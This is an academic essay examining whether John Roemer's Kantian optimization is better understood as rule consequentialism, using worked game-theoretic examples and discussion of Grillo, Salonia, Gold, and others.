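Roemer took the idea of a simple Kantian equilibrium from Brekke, Kverndokk and Nyborg (2003). Their paper, *An Economic Model of Moral Motivation*, describes people who like to think of themselves as socially responsible. These people compare what they contribute to public goods with a moral ideal, the contribution that would maximize social welfare if everyone made it, and they may fall short of that ideal. The ideal depends on circumstances, so a government can change contributions by changing what people regard as ideal, and a financial incentive can backfire.

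Let Vᵢ(E, …, E) be what person i gets if everyone chooses E. Brekke and colleagues have each person look for the E that maximizes the sum

V₁(E, …, E) + … + Vₙ(E, …, E).

Roemer has person i maximize only their own payoff, Vᵢ(E, …, E). In a symmetric game, everyone gets the same payoff V when all choose E, so the sum of payoffs is n times V, and the same E maximizes both the sum and each person's payoff. Roemer's fisher and a rule utilitarian would therefore choose the same hours on the fishing lake.

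Roemer's optimizer and Harsanyi's rule utilitarian agree even in games where full cooperation is not the best common strategy. Roemer analyses prisoner's dilemmas in which a player gains a lot by exploiting the other. Suppose both players get 0 if they cooperate and −3 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 12 and the cooperator she exploits gets −6. If the players may randomize, the best common strategy is to cooperate with probability two thirds, which gives each of them 1 on average. A rule utilitarian looking for one strategy for both would choose it too. But the optimizer would disagree with a planner who wanted the largest total and could give the players different instructions. That planner would have one of them defect, for a total of 6 instead of 2.

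The theories have different implications when people differ. Suppose A and B can each contribute to a common project. Each contribution, whoever makes it, adds 3 to A's payoff and 1 to B's, and subtracts 2.5 from the contributor's. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 3.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 1 |
| A does not | 3, −1.5 | 0, 0 |

If both contribute, A gets 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 and B gets 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, a total of 3. If only one contributes, the total is 1.5, and if neither does, it is 0. A rule utilitarian would have both contribute, even if she could write separate rules for A and B, because every other combination gives a lower total.

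As Kantian optimizers, A contributes because 3.5 is more than 0, and B does not because −0.5 is less than 0. No common action is best for both, so the game has no simple Kantian equilibrium. If each acts on her own comparison, A contributes alone and the total is 1.5. Two Nash optimizers would do the same, because contributing gains A 0.5 and loses B 1.5, whatever the other does.

This outcome is Pareto efficient. If B contributed, A's payoff would rise by 3 but B's would fall by 1.5. A could compensate B by paying her 2, which would leave each with 1.5, but the game does not allow payments. Roemer's proofs that Kantian equilibria are Pareto efficient therefore do not make his theory utilitarian, since an efficient outcome can still have a total payoff well below the maximum.

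B's refusal is also hard to defend on impartial grounds. A prioritarian who gave her payoff five times the weight of A's would still get 3.5 − 2.5 = 1 from universal contribution, which is above zero. He would side with her only if he gave it more than seven times the weight. Hooker might excuse her if teaching a rule that required such sacrifices were too burdensome, but he would be weighing that burden for everyone. B needs none of these arguments, and she doesn't have to decide whether a unit of A's payoff matters as much as a unit of her own. A utilitarian assumes that it does when he adds their payoffs to get 3.

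### An even chance of either role

Suppose now that A and B must decide before they know who will have which role, and that each has an even chance of either. Universal contribution is worth ½ × 3.5 + ½ × (−0.5) = 1.5 to each of them, and universal refusal is worth 0. Both Kantian optimizers contribute, and the rule utilitarian agrees. In general, a person with an equal chance of each of n roles expects

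(1/n) × [V₁(E, …, E) + … + Vₙ(E, …, E)],

which is average welfare. Whatever maximizes it also maximizes the total, so self-interest leads her to the utilitarian's choice. The chance need not be exactly even in this example. She would refuse to contribute only if she were more than seven eighths likely to be B.

According to Grillo's *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (2026), Alger and Weibull handle unequal games by giving all players the same probability of occupying each role.

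Roemer does it too when chance assigns the roles. In one of his examples, a coin toss decides which of two players will divide a dollar, and the winner could keep it all. Before the toss, a player who dislikes risk would prefer that both follow the rule "split it equally" rather than gamble on winning, so the Kantian division is half each.

His trust game has two stages. Both players start with the same sum, say 10 dollars. The first may send any part of it to the second, who receives three times the amount sent and may send some back. Self-interested players who reason backwards from the last stage send nothing. Two risk-averse Kantians who don't yet know which of them will go first would want the first player to send all 10 dollars and the second, who would then have 40, to return 20.

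Roemer compares this solution with an experiment in which Cox, Ostrom and colleagues had students play 34 such games. In 11 of them the first player sent everything, and in nine of those the second player returned at least the original stake. Only three pairs played the full Kantian solution, while four played the selfish one. Interviews afterwards linked sending everything with trust in others. Roemer concludes that he can't reject the hypothesis that a significant number of people are Kantian optimizers. So few pairs played the full solution that the data support only this modest claim. The data also can't distinguish his hypothesis from Harsanyi's, because a rule utilitarian would recommend the same moves.

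The two theories differ again once people learn their roles. When B finds out that she is B, the total from universal contribution is still 3, so the rule utilitarian still wants her to contribute, but her own payoff has changed from an expected 1.5 to a certain loss of 0.5. A Kantian optimizer who uses what she now knows has no reason to contribute unless she has bound herself in advance. Roemer thinks that people who win the coin toss often share the dollar anyway, because the arbitrariness of the draw reminds them that they are all in the same boat. That may be true of a coin toss, but it is less likely to move someone who never had a chance of being A.

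This doesn't matter for Harsanyi, because the equal chance he assumes is part of what it means to judge morally. B must reason as if she might have been A, whether or not she ever could have been. Grillo's voting paper questions how far this reasoning can go in politics, where people disagree about policy itself. Voters who don't yet know how far they will have to travel to the polling station can easily agree on a rule, but a committed socialist will find it harder to reason as if she might turn out to be a conservative.

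### A universalized egoism

Even in symmetric games, where Kantian optimization and rule consequentialism recommend the same actions, they do so for different reasons. Walker and Ostrom described social dilemmas as conflicts between narrow self-interest and the group's interest. Roemer calls this reading gratuitous because his Kantian player cooperates for her own sake.

Yet Kantian B differs from an ordinary egoist, who would hope that A contributes while she does not, which would give her 1. Kantian B ignores that possibility and chooses the rule that neither contributes, which would give her 0.

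Universalizing can also leave a self-interested person worse off than ordinary selfishness would. In an example from Grillo's 2026 paper, two people with incomes of 1 and 3 pay into a public good, and each person's payoff is the total fund multiplied by the income she has left. In the Nash equilibrium, the poorer person pays nothing and the richer pays 1.5, so their payoffs are 1.5 and 2.25. In the multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, each pays half her income, so their payoffs are 1 and 3. The combined payoff rises from 3.75 to 4, the highest possible, but the poorer person loses a third of hers. Grillo objects that the poorer person could reasonably ask whether this kind of cooperation is in her interest.

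Outside symmetric games, Kantian optimization is therefore best understood as universalized egoism, in which each person chooses the rule that would be best for her if everyone followed it. Its recommendations can still maximize total welfare, as they do in Grillo's example and among his voters with equal costs, but this depends on the payoffs and is not the chooser's aim.

Grillo tentatively describes Kantian optimizers as "egoistic (non-utilitarian) rule-consequentialist agents". Some consequentialists already give extra weight to the welfare of people close to the agent, and one could see Roemer's optimizer as the extreme case, an agent who gives all the weight to herself. Hooker sets such partial theories aside because he thinks a moral theory explains more if it doesn't start by assuming that some people count more than others. If impartiality is part of the definition of rule consequentialism,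 B is not a rule consequentialist when she refuses to contribute, even though she ranked the two rules by their results.

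## The argument that Kantian optimization is rule consequentialist

Apart from counting only her own payoff, B reasons much as a rule consequentialist does. Some writers give this resemblance more weight than Roemer's own name for his theory. Their objection amounts to an argument with three premises:

1. Kantian optimization picks an action by the value of what would follow if everyone adopted it.
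2. A theory that picks actions in this way is rule consequentialist.
3. Kant's formula of universal law rejects maxims because they lead to a contradiction, and it ranks nothing.

Therefore Kantian optimization belongs with rule consequentialism rather than with Kant.

The premise about Kantian optimization just restates Roemer's definition. If the premise about Kant is also true, Roemer's procedure differs from Kant's. But a procedure can differ from Kant's without being rule consequentialist, so the argument also needs the premise that every theory with this structure is rule consequentialist.

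### The critics

Grillo objects in a footnote to his 2026 paper on unequal games that economists who call their approach Kantian have people choose according to the consequences of universalization, which is closer to rule consequentialism than to Kant's categorical imperative. He is referring to a line of work that began with Laffont, but the objection also applies to his own model, in which each person picks the strategy that would give her the highest payoff if the others behaved like her. He claims only that the approach is "closer" to rule consequentialism, and he still uses the word "Kantian", preceded by "so-called".

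Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, is more tentative. He calls the connection with Kant's ideas quite loose and mentions rule utilitarianism as another possible interpretation. He also explains that three lines of research, including Roemer's, arrived at the same definition for different reasons. The second comes from Douglas Hofstadter, who argued that if reasoning dictates an answer, everyone should arrive at it independently. A "superrational" player in a symmetric game therefore expects the others to do whatever she does and only needs to compare the outcomes in which everyone acts alike. The third is team reasoning, in which a player asks what *we* should do and then does her part.

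All three kinds of player cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. The superrational player relies on a prediction and the team reasoner on a group's aim, and neither has to believe that defecting is wrong. So people can choose by the results of universal adoption without being rule consequentialists, because a rule consequentialist also believes that such results determine which acts are right.

In "Kantian Kantian Optimization", part of a 2020 symposium on Roemer's *How We Cooperate* in the *Erasmus Journal for Philosophy and Economics*, Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees pointed out that Roemer's theory prescribes an action in a game, whereas the categorical imperative prescribes the maxim people should apply when they choose their actions. Roemer repeats the point in *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier* (2020) and adds, "I presume this is correct."

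### Actions, plans and maxims

This is a real concession, because people can take the same action on different maxims. Kant's shopkeeper may charge fair prices out of prudence or honesty. In *Constructing the Formula of Universal Law*, Braham and van Hees define a maxim as a rule that assigns two intentions to each possible world, one about what to do and one about what outcome to bring about. A row in a payoff table specifies only what to do.

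In some of Roemer's games, such as the ultimatum game, the players choose more than a single action. One player proposes how to divide a dollar, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. In Roemer's version a coin toss decides who proposes, and a Kantian makes a plan for both roles. If she would keep 70 cents as the proposer, she must also want the other player to keep 70 cents in that position, so she must be ready to accept 30. If she dislikes risk, her best plan is to offer half and accept nothing less.

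Such a plan contains two parts of O'Neill's form for a maxim, the circumstances and the action. It omits the end only because Roemer's optimizer always has the same one, which is to get the best result for herself. Kant's test can permit an action done for one purpose and reject the same action done for another, but Roemer's optimizer does not need that distinction.

If Roemer's theory isn't Kantian because it selects actions instead of maxims, as Braham and van Hees argue, then it isn't rule consequentialist in Hooker's sense either, because Hooker's theory selects whole codes of rules. Roemer's theory is closer to Harsanyi's, which compares complete plans of action and, like Roemer's, leaves out people's reasons for following them.

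In the same reply, Roemer admits that he had been ambiguous about whether Kantian optimization is a rational approach or a moral one. His earlier papers give both accounts. In *How we cooperate … perhaps*, he wrote that playing the strategy one would like everyone to play is "motivated entirely by self-interest". Roemer (2017), in *A theory of cooperation with an application to market socialism*, instead describes people who play it because they believe it is the right thing to do, and places their morality in the way they optimize. Natalie Gold reviewed *How we cooperate* during the COVID-19 lockdown, when some official messages urged people to protect themselves and their families and others urged them to do their duty. She thought Roemer's theory belonged firmly with the appeals to duty.

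The ambiguity affects the objection because rule consequentialism is a theory of which acts are wrong. If Kantian optimization is only advice on how to catch more fish for less effort, it isn't a theory of right and wrong, and neither "Kantian" nor "rule consequentialist" describes it. The objection applies only if Roemer, or somebody who uses his theory, adds that people *ought* to choose this way.

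The social theorist Jon Elster would object to calling many of Roemer's cooperators "Kantian" for another reason. Roemer reports that Elster reserves the word for people who cooperate however few others do, and calls Roemer's conditional Kantians "quasi-moral". Elster's objection is to the conditions people attach to cooperating, so it would apply even if consequences played no part in their reasoning.

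### A dilemma in which Kantians sometimes defect

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, Kantian optimizers cooperate, and a follower of Kant would hardly object. The two procedures differ more clearly in dilemmas where players may randomize. Roemer writes the payoffs in these dilemmas using two positive numbers, b and c, where c is larger than b.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
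| Cooperate | 0, 0 | −c, 1 |
| Defect | 1, −c | −b, −b |

Suppose both players cooperate with probability p. With probability p(1 − p) a player defects alone and gets 1. With the same probability she cooperates alone and loses c. With probability (1 − p)² both defect and she loses b. Her expected payoff is therefore

V(p, p) = (1 − c)p(1 − p) − b(1 − p)².

A Kantian optimizer looks for the p that makes this as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

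(1 − c)(1 − 2p) + 2b(1 − p) = 0,

and solving for p gives

p* = (1 − c + 2b) / (2(1 − c + b)).

This solution holds when c is less than 1. A lone defector then gains more than her victim loses, so some exploitation improves both players' prospects as long as neither knows who will exploit whom. When c is 1 or more, Kantian optimizers always cooperate.

Take b = 0.2 and c = 0.5. Then p* is 0.9/1.4, or about 0.64.

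| Probability with which both cooperate | Expected payoff of each |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.075 |
| 0.64 | 0.089 |
| 0.8 | 0.072 |
| 1 | 0 |

If both follow the best policy, both cooperate about 41 per cent of the time, one exploits the other about 46 per cent of the time, and both defect the remaining 13 per cent. Roemer remarks that cooperation in his sense does not always produce what we might intuitively consider ideal cooperative behaviour.

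The policy still requires some self-restraint. When a player's randomizing device selects cooperation, she expects to lose about 0.18 by cooperating. She would expect to gain about 0.57 by defecting, because the other player probably cooperates. Always defecting to exploit such partners fails Kant's test on the practical reading, since each player would lose 0.2 if everyone did it. Kantian optimization also rules it out.

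The procedures differ on the remaining options. Suppose a player's purpose is to do better than she would under mutual defection. Any positive probability of cooperating achieves this if both players adopt it, so on the practical reading she may cooperate half the time, 64 per cent of the time or always. A Kantian optimizer has to choose 64 per cent and regard constant cooperation as a mistake.

Istrate analyses a puzzle of Hofstadter's that has the same structure. Each of 20 people may send in their name for a prize, and a person wins only if nobody else sends one. The maxim of sending a name in order to win defeats its own purpose, because if everyone follows it, nobody wins. If each person instead rolls a twenty-sided die and sends a name only on a 1, each has about a 1.9 per cent chance of the prize. With a ten-sided die, the chance is about 1.4 per cent. A test for contradiction gives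 no reason to prefer the twenty-sided die, since both policies give everyone some chance of winning, but a Kantian optimizer must choose it.

### A promise kept 64 per cent of the time

The mixed policy looks worse if defecting means breaking a promise. Suppose the two players promise each other to cooperate, and each then keeps her word with probability 0.64. Kant forbids lying promises without exception, but a contradiction test might not reject this policy. The false promiser in his example never repays, whereas people might still believe promises that others keep 64 per cent of the time.

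A loan is a better test here than the game, because both players in the game randomize regardless of what they have been told. Suppose every borrower promised to repay and then let chance decide, with a 64 per cent probability of repaying. If lenders knew this, a lender who wanted to break even would ask for about 156 dollars back for every 100 lent. Loans would be expensive, but people could still get them, and promises to repay would still have a use. On the logical reading, the borrower's maxim therefore involves no contradiction in conception. Millgram's example of airline passengers who still believe the timetables suggests that people can keep trusting despite a good deal of disappointment.

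On the practical reading, the verdict depends on what the borrower wants. If he wants ready cash, he still gets it under universal adoption. If he wants to pay back less than he borrowed, universal adoption defeats his purpose, because lenders raise the repayment to 156 dollars to allow for dishonesty. A 64 per cent chance of paying that costs him about 100 dollars on average, which is what he borrowed.

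Kleingeld's reading supports a stricter verdict. She assumes that everyone in the imagined world knows the law, so the lender knows that the borrower will leave repayment to chance and receives a statement of odds rather than a promise. One can therefore argue that nobody can sincerely promise to do something while planning to leave it to chance, and that the maxim fails whether the probability of repayment is 64 or 99 per cent. A builder who promises to finish by May knows that he may fail but intends to succeed, whereas the randomizing borrower has already decided to accept a 36 per cent chance of breaking his word.

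A maxim that passes the contradiction in conception test may still fail the contradiction in the will test. If people kept promises of every kind only 64 per cent of the time, a project that depended on five separate promises would succeed about 11 per cent of the time. Rational agents can't foresee which projects they will take up, so they could hardly will such a world. This argument is weaker against a maxim that covers only games with these particular payoffs, where little else depends on whether people keep their promises.

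Whether a contradiction test rejects the policy therefore depends on how the formula is read and how widely the maxim applies. This is awkward for anyone who expects the formula to be as strict about promises as Kant was. It does not undermine the premise that the formula ranks nothing, because a lenient reading that permits the borrower to repay 64 per cent of the time also permits him to repay always. Forschler's dice-roller passes the test for the same reason.

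The optimizer's reasons for being honest differ from Kant's. Kant rejects the false promise regardless of how much harm it does, whereas a broken promise matters to the optimizer only if it changes the payoffs. If betrayal hurts the victim more, so that c rises from 0.5 to 0.9, she keeps her word about 83 per cent of the time, and at c = 1 she always keeps it.

In this respect the Kantian optimizer resembles a rule utilitarian. Harsanyi counted the effects of a rule on people's confidence in one another, and in this game he could do so by raising b or c. With the same payoffs, he would choose the same probability as she would. Other rule consequentialists would choose differently. For example, a prioritarian might count every loss double because it falls on someone who ends up badly off. He would in effect set c at 1 and b at 0.4, and would have both players always cooperate. So even in a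 symmetric game, where everyone's interests are the same at the start, Kantian optimization matches rule consequentialism only if the rule consequentialist's theory of value adds up expected payoffs.

### Choices that fit no ranking of actual outcomes

Rule consequentialism is a kind of consequentialism, so the objection would fail if Kantian optimizers were not consequentialists. In *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games*, Salonia (2025) calls universalization "a non-consequentialist motivation" and supports this description with a game in which two players each go left, middle or right.

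| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The row player universalizes, comparing only the outcomes in which both players make the same choice. Each gets 1 if both go left and nothing if both go middle or both go right, so he goes left whatever he expects the other player to do. Salonia considers two expectations the row player might have. In the first, the other player is equally likely to go left or middle, and in the second, she is equally likely to go middle or right.

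| His action | Chance of 1 if she goes left or middle | Chance of 1 if she goes middle or right | His payoff if both do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Right | ½ | ½ | 0 |

When he expects left or middle, he takes a half chance of 1 over nothing for certain, as anyone would expect. But when he expects middle or right, he takes nothing for certain over a half chance of 1. No consistent ranking of what he actually stands to get can produce both choices. He isn't indifferent between the two prospects either, since he has a definite reason to go left each time. Salonia notes that the puzzle doesn't arise for people who are selfish, altruistic or averse to inequality, because they all rank the actual outcomes.

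A player who only partly universalizes can make the same puzzling choice. Suppose he resembles Alger and Weibull's agent, who gives weight κ to the imagined case and the rest to what he actually expects. When he expects middle or right, going left is worth κ to him and each of the other actions is worth (1 − κ)/2, so he goes left whenever κ is more than one third.

Salonia derives from his model the more general prediction that universalizers obey the independence axiom only among actions that they universalize in the same way. Economists usually assume this axiom, under which mixing each of two options with the same third option at the same odds does not change which one a person prefers. It implies that a gamble between two actions can never be better than the better of the two. In Roemer's dilemma, the Kantian optimizer violates the axiom, because she values cooperating for certain at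 0 and defecting for certain at −0.2, but the right mixture of them at 0.089. A Nash optimizer, who takes the other player's behaviour as fixed, could never rank a mixture above both of the actions in it.

How much this proves depends on what counts as a consequence. The player who goes left disregards what he will actually get, but he cares about what he would get if both players acted alike. Salonia (2024), in an earlier version of *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games*, calls the first kind of consequence material and the second counterfactual. He proves that a person's choices fit a ranking of pairs, each combining a material and a counterfactual consequence, provided she ranks two actions equally whenever they give the same chances of the same pairs. He calls this condition Extended Consequentialism. The player in the three-action game satisfies it, because only going left has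 an imagined payoff of 1 and he goes left both times.

The imagined payoff of 1 comes from the rules of the game and does not depend on how anyone describes the act, so counting it as a consequence does not make every motive consequentialist. Salonia agrees that the idea would become trivial if the chosen act were included among its own consequences. Anyone could then list "I kept my promise" among the results of keeping a promise.

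One could also tie the universalizer's choice to actual consequences by saying that he acts for the satisfaction of having done right. Roemer thinks this reverses cause and effect. He gets a warm glow when his daughter grasps the quadratic formula, but that isn't why he taught it to her.

Rule consequentialists use imagined consequences too. Early rule consequentialists asked what would happen if everyone complied with a rule, and someone who asks this would also go left in both of Salonia's cases. That person's choices wouldn't fit any ranking of actual outcomes either. Similarly, Hooker's employee must not lie to her boss, even though the lie would do slightly more good. By Salonia's definition, these rule consequentialists are also non-consequentialists. Salonia's result distinguishes universalizers from people who judge each act by its own results, but it doesn't show whether universalizers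 are rule consequentialists.

Some rule consequentialists would not go left in both cases. Harsanyi's utilitarian imagines a common strategy only for fellow utilitarians and takes everyone else's behaviour as fixed. If she thought the other player was not a utilitarian and would go middle or right, she would go middle or right herself. Hooker's code could also include a rule for dealing with people who don't follow it.

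Salonia also argues that a consequentialist will always give up an action for enough money, whereas no amount of money compensates a universalizer for being unable to act as he thinks best. This doesn't separate universalizers from rule consequentialists either, because if the best code forbids an employee to tell a certain lie, telling it is wrong however much money he is offered.

Salonia and Roemer disagree about how to describe the universalizer's mind. Roemer separates her preferences from her method of optimizing. Salonia considers it simpler to drop that distinction and give her a preference among actions that depends partly on what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Roemer's description makes her look more like a rule consequentialist, who also starts with an account of what is good and adds a separate account of how acts should relate to it. On Salonia's description, she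 just has an unusual preference that people with quite different moral theories could share.

### The charge of magical thinking

Elster suspects that Kantian optimization is rooted in magical thinking. Istrate quotes him as saying that people who think this way act on the belief that they can influence things outside their control, or act as if they believed it. The economist Robert Frank calls the same mistake "voodoo causation". A fisher who goes home early because she would like everyone to do so seems to act as if her leaving would make the others leave too.

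Salonia answers that universalizers and magical thinkers have different beliefs. He uses Daley and Sadowski's definition of a magical thinker as someone who expects the other player to be more likely to take an action if she takes it herself. Salonia's universalizer doesn't believe this. In the three-action game, he can be certain that the other player will go middle or right, expect to get nothing by going left, and still go left. A magical thinker who went left would expect the other player to go left too.

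An observer could not tell a selfish magical thinker from a partial universalizer in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1 from Gold's table, the magical thinker cooperates if she believes that doing so raises the probability that the other player cooperates by more than one half. The partial universalizer cooperates if κ is more than one half. The observer could distinguish them by offering a side bet on the other player's move. After deciding to cooperate, the magical thinker would accept worse odds on the other player cooperating, while the odds the universalizer would accept would stay the same.

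Salonia's answer defends the universalizer against Elster's charge that she holds a false belief, but not against his charge that she acts *as if* she held it. Istrate replies that people do reason this way, citing experiments in which people used universalization to judge whether an act was moral. That is a good reason for an economist to model such people, but it doesn't show that they reason well.

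The charge also does not help to decide between the two labels, since Forschler's similar complaint applied to both Kant's formula and rule utilitarianism. A Kantian can answer with Korsgaard's account of sufficient reasons, and a rule consequentialist can reply that the imagined world shows which code is best and that people ought to follow that code even when others don't.

Roemer can appeal to trust. If a player has reason to think that the others will optimize as she does, she can expect the outcome she imagines without magical thinking. But trust gives her reason to believe only that the others will probably cooperate. In the dilemma with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, a selfish player who is sure the others will cooperate can get 3 by defecting instead of 2 by cooperating. Trust makes cooperating safer, but it also makes defecting more profitable. To explain why she shouldn't take the 3,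 Roemer has to appeal to something besides her payoff, such as the belief that cooperating is the right thing to do.

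## What counts as everyone acting in the same way

Kant, the rule consequentialist and Roemer's optimizer all imagine people doing the same thing, so each has to decide which differences between people's actions to ignore. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is already settled because both players have an action labelled "cooperate" in the payoff table. In other cases, someone has to choose how to describe the actions, and the reasons for that choice affect whether a theory looks more like Kant's or like rule consequentialism.

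### Describing a maxim

In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1958) objected that Kant's rule is useless unless he specifies what counts as a relevant description of an action. She thought Kant was so strict about lying that it never occurred to him to describe a lie as anything but just a lie, for instance as a lie told in particular circumstances.

Suppose the man who needs a loan was born in a leap year and dreamt of a heron last night. His maxim is to make a false promise whenever all three of these conditions hold. Few borrowers would ever meet them, so if all who did made false promises, lenders would lose a little money and go on lending, and he would get his loan. His maxim therefore passes on both the logical and the practical reading, although he tells the lender the same lie he would tell without the extra conditions. There is no contradiction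 in the will either, because so few broken promises would hardly frustrate anyone's projects. Kleingeld's assumption that everyone knows the law doesn't rule out the maxim, because a lender can't tell what a borrower dreamt.

Kantians usually reply that the maxim must be the one the man actually acts on. Mandle supports this reply by treating maxims as causal laws that explain the actions we attribute to people. If the man would have made the promise without the dream, the dream doesn't explain his action, so his maxim is the ordinary one, which fails.

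The reply deals with conditions that people add just to get a maxim through the test, but not with a superstitious man who really does lie only after dreaming of herons. His maxim passes, even though he still deceives the lender. A Kantian could say that a decent person has learned that dreams have no bearing on debts, but then the test relies partly on moral training that comes before it.

Anscombe made the same charge against Mill. He held that if an action falls under only one principle established on grounds of utility, we should judge it by that principle. She replied that people can describe almost any action so that it falls under several such principles.

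Unlike Kant, a rule consequentialist can use consequences to decide how finely a rule should describe the acts it covers. Hooker can compare a code that contains the heron exception with one that doesn't. The exception would do no good and people would have to learn it, so the best code leaves it out. But an exception for lies that prevent disasters does enough good to be worth teaching.

### Naming the strategies

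Roemer's optimizer chooses an action rather than a maxim, as Roemer accepted in 2020. The difficulty for the optimizer is therefore how to describe the actions. Natalie Gold calls simple Kantian equilibrium "an equilibrium under a description" and illustrates the problem with a telephone call.

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis imagined two people whose phone call is cut off. They reconnect only if one calls back and the other waits. Suppose their options are "call back" and "wait", and each gets 1 if they reconnect and 0 if they don't. A Kantian optimizer gets 0 whether both call or both wait. Her best common policy is for each to toss a coin, which reconnects them half the time.

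Without changing anything about the telephone case, we can rename the options "call back if you made the original call" and "call back if you didn't". The two people reconnect if they both follow the same option, although they still need some way to choose which one. Lewis concluded that any combination of actions counts as everyone doing the same thing under some description. He doubted that it matters which description is more natural, and he defined coordination without relying on sameness. Gold remarks that Roemer took the approach Lewis rejected.

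Roemer himself renames the options in the battle of the sexes, a game in which a couple choose between a dance and a boxing match. In Gold's version, if they go to the same event, the one who prefers it gets 3 and the other gets 2. If they go separately, each gets 1 at their own favourite event and 0 at the other's. When the options are called "dance" and "boxing", the couple disagree about the best common action, as A and B did about their common project, so the game has no simple Kantian equilibrium. Roemer's new names make the game symmetric.

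| | Partner picks own favourite | Partner picks the other's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Own favourite | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Other's favourite | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

If the players don't randomize, the best common action is for each to go to their own favourite event. Each then gets 1, although both would prefer to be together at either event. Roemer's efficiency theorem doesn't apply because the game isn't strictly monotone. A partner who gives way helps a player who doesn't, but hurts one who also gives way.

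If each goes to their own favourite with probability p, each has an expected payoff of 5p − 4p². This is highest at p = 5/8, where it is about 1.56. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, each goes to their own favourite with probability 3/4 and expects 1.5. The Kantians go to their partner's favourite more often and do slightly better, but they still expect less than the 2 that a partner gets from an evening together at the other's favourite.

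The problem grows if the couple go out every week. Taking turns would beat randomizing, but they could start with either event and switch every week or every second week. Gold points out that with so many candidate rules, an economist could explain almost any behaviour afterwards by fitting a rule to it. Roemer had made a similar complaint about economists who add new motives to people's preferences.

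Salonia finds the same weakness in his game of left, middle and right. The universalizer always goes left because it is the only choice that yields a payoff of 1 when both players make it. But if we swap the labels "middle" and "right" for one player, all three choices yield 1 when both players make the same one, so the universalizer no longer has a special reason to go left.

### Ten per cent more or six minutes more

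When actions are amounts, such as hours of work, people can choose different amounts and still ask whether they would want everyone to change in the same way. Let the players choose E₁, …, Eₙ. In Roemer's multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, nobody wants everyone to scale their amounts by the same factor, so for every player i and every a ≥ 0,

Vᵢ(E₁, …, Eₙ) ≥ Vᵢ(aE₁, …, aEₙ).

In an additive Kantian equilibrium, no player would want everyone to add or subtract the same amount. For every player i and every feasible b,

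Vᵢ(E₁, …, Eₙ) ≥ Vᵢ(E₁ + b, …, Eₙ + b).

In Gold's illustration, a worker thinking of working 10 per cent more asks whether she would like everyone to do so. If she is thinking of a two-hour nap, she asks whether she would like everyone to take one.

Roemer shows that each way of thinking is efficient only when it matches how people share what they produce. Suppose one fisher works 2 hours and another works 6, and together they catch 40 fish. One more hour by either would add 3 fish to the total. The result is efficient only if each weighs an hour of her own effort against those 3 fish.

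If both work 10 per cent more, they work 0.8 hours longer in total and catch 2.4 more fish, or 3 per extra hour. When they share the catch in proportion to hours, the first fisher gets 0.6 extra fish for 0.2 extra hours and the second gets 1.8 for 0.6, so each also gains 3 per hour, which is the right figure. When they share equally, each gets 1.2 extra fish, so the first gains 6 per hour and the second only 2. The first will then want everyone to work too much, and the second too little. If both add six minutes instead, equal sharing gives the right figure. The table shows what each fisher gains per extra hour of her own work, with the fisher who works less listed first.

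| | Catch shared by hours | Catch shared equally |
|---|---|---|
| Both work 10 per cent more | 3 and 3 | 6 and 2 |
| Both work six minutes more | about 4 and 2 | 3 and 3 |

Gold reports three replies from Roemer to the worry that people might pick the wrong way of thinking. The first is that cultures vary, so some societies may never find the efficient way. The second is that evolution will favour the societies that do. The third is that he sees the theory mainly as advice for groups that want to cooperate. Gold finds this last reply a little disingenuous, because Roemer also presents the theory as explaining why people already recycle and vote.

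### A fund that costs the poorer player

The description of the action matters more for Grillo's two players, who pay into a common fund from incomes of 1 and 3. Each player's payoff is the fund multiplied by the income she keeps. In the Nash equilibrium, the payoffs are 1.5 and 2.25.

Suppose they look for an amount z that both should pay. The poorer player gets 2z(1 − z) and wants z to be 0.5, while the richer gets 2z(3 − z) and wants it to be 1.5. They agree if they look instead for a fraction f of income that both should pay. The poorer player then gets 4f(1 − f) and the richer gets three times as much, so both want f to be 0.5.

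The resulting contributions, 0.5 and 1.5, are also a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium. If both players multiplied them by a, the poorer player would get 2a − a² and the richer would again get three times as much. Both payoffs are highest at a = 1, where the poorer player gets 1, less than her Nash payoff. She can't do better in an additive Kantian equilibrium, because this game has none. In the only candidate, the richer player pays 2 and the poorer pays nothing, but the richer would then rather cut her contribution to 1.5.

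*Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (Sloev and Lianos 2026) studies players with the same preferences. It finds that scaling contributions leaves the poorer player better off than the Nash outcome only if the other's income is less than 1.25 times hers. It also considers players who scale what they keep instead of what they pay. Their choices are the same, since a player keeps whatever she doesn't pay, but the equilibria change. With incomes of 1 and 3, any division in which the players keep 2 in total is now a multiplicative equilibrium. If they keep equal amounts, the richer pays 2, the poorer pays nothing, and each has a payoff of 2. The poorer player would therefore prefer to scale what they keep, while the richer would prefer to scale what they pay.

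### Equal gains and equal sacrifices

Grillo thinks cooperation should benefit everyone who takes part. He therefore calls strategies alike when, played together, they give all players the same gain over the Nash outcome. Each player asks what she would do if the others' strategies were like hers in this sense. Since the gains are equal, all players prefer the outcome with the highest total payoff. The highest possible total is 4, which is 0.25 more than the Nash total, so each player gains 0.125. The payoffs are then 1.625 and 2.375, and the contributions are 0.1875 and 1.8125.

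These contributions are alike only in their results. Under Grillo's definition, the poorer player's contribution of 0.1875 matches a contribution of 1.8125 from the richer player. It also matches a contribution of 0.1875 from the richer player, because each player would then end up about 1.2 below her Nash payoff. Grillo selects the larger contribution, which both players prefer. If the richer player contributed 1, no contribution by the poorer player would count as acting in the same way.

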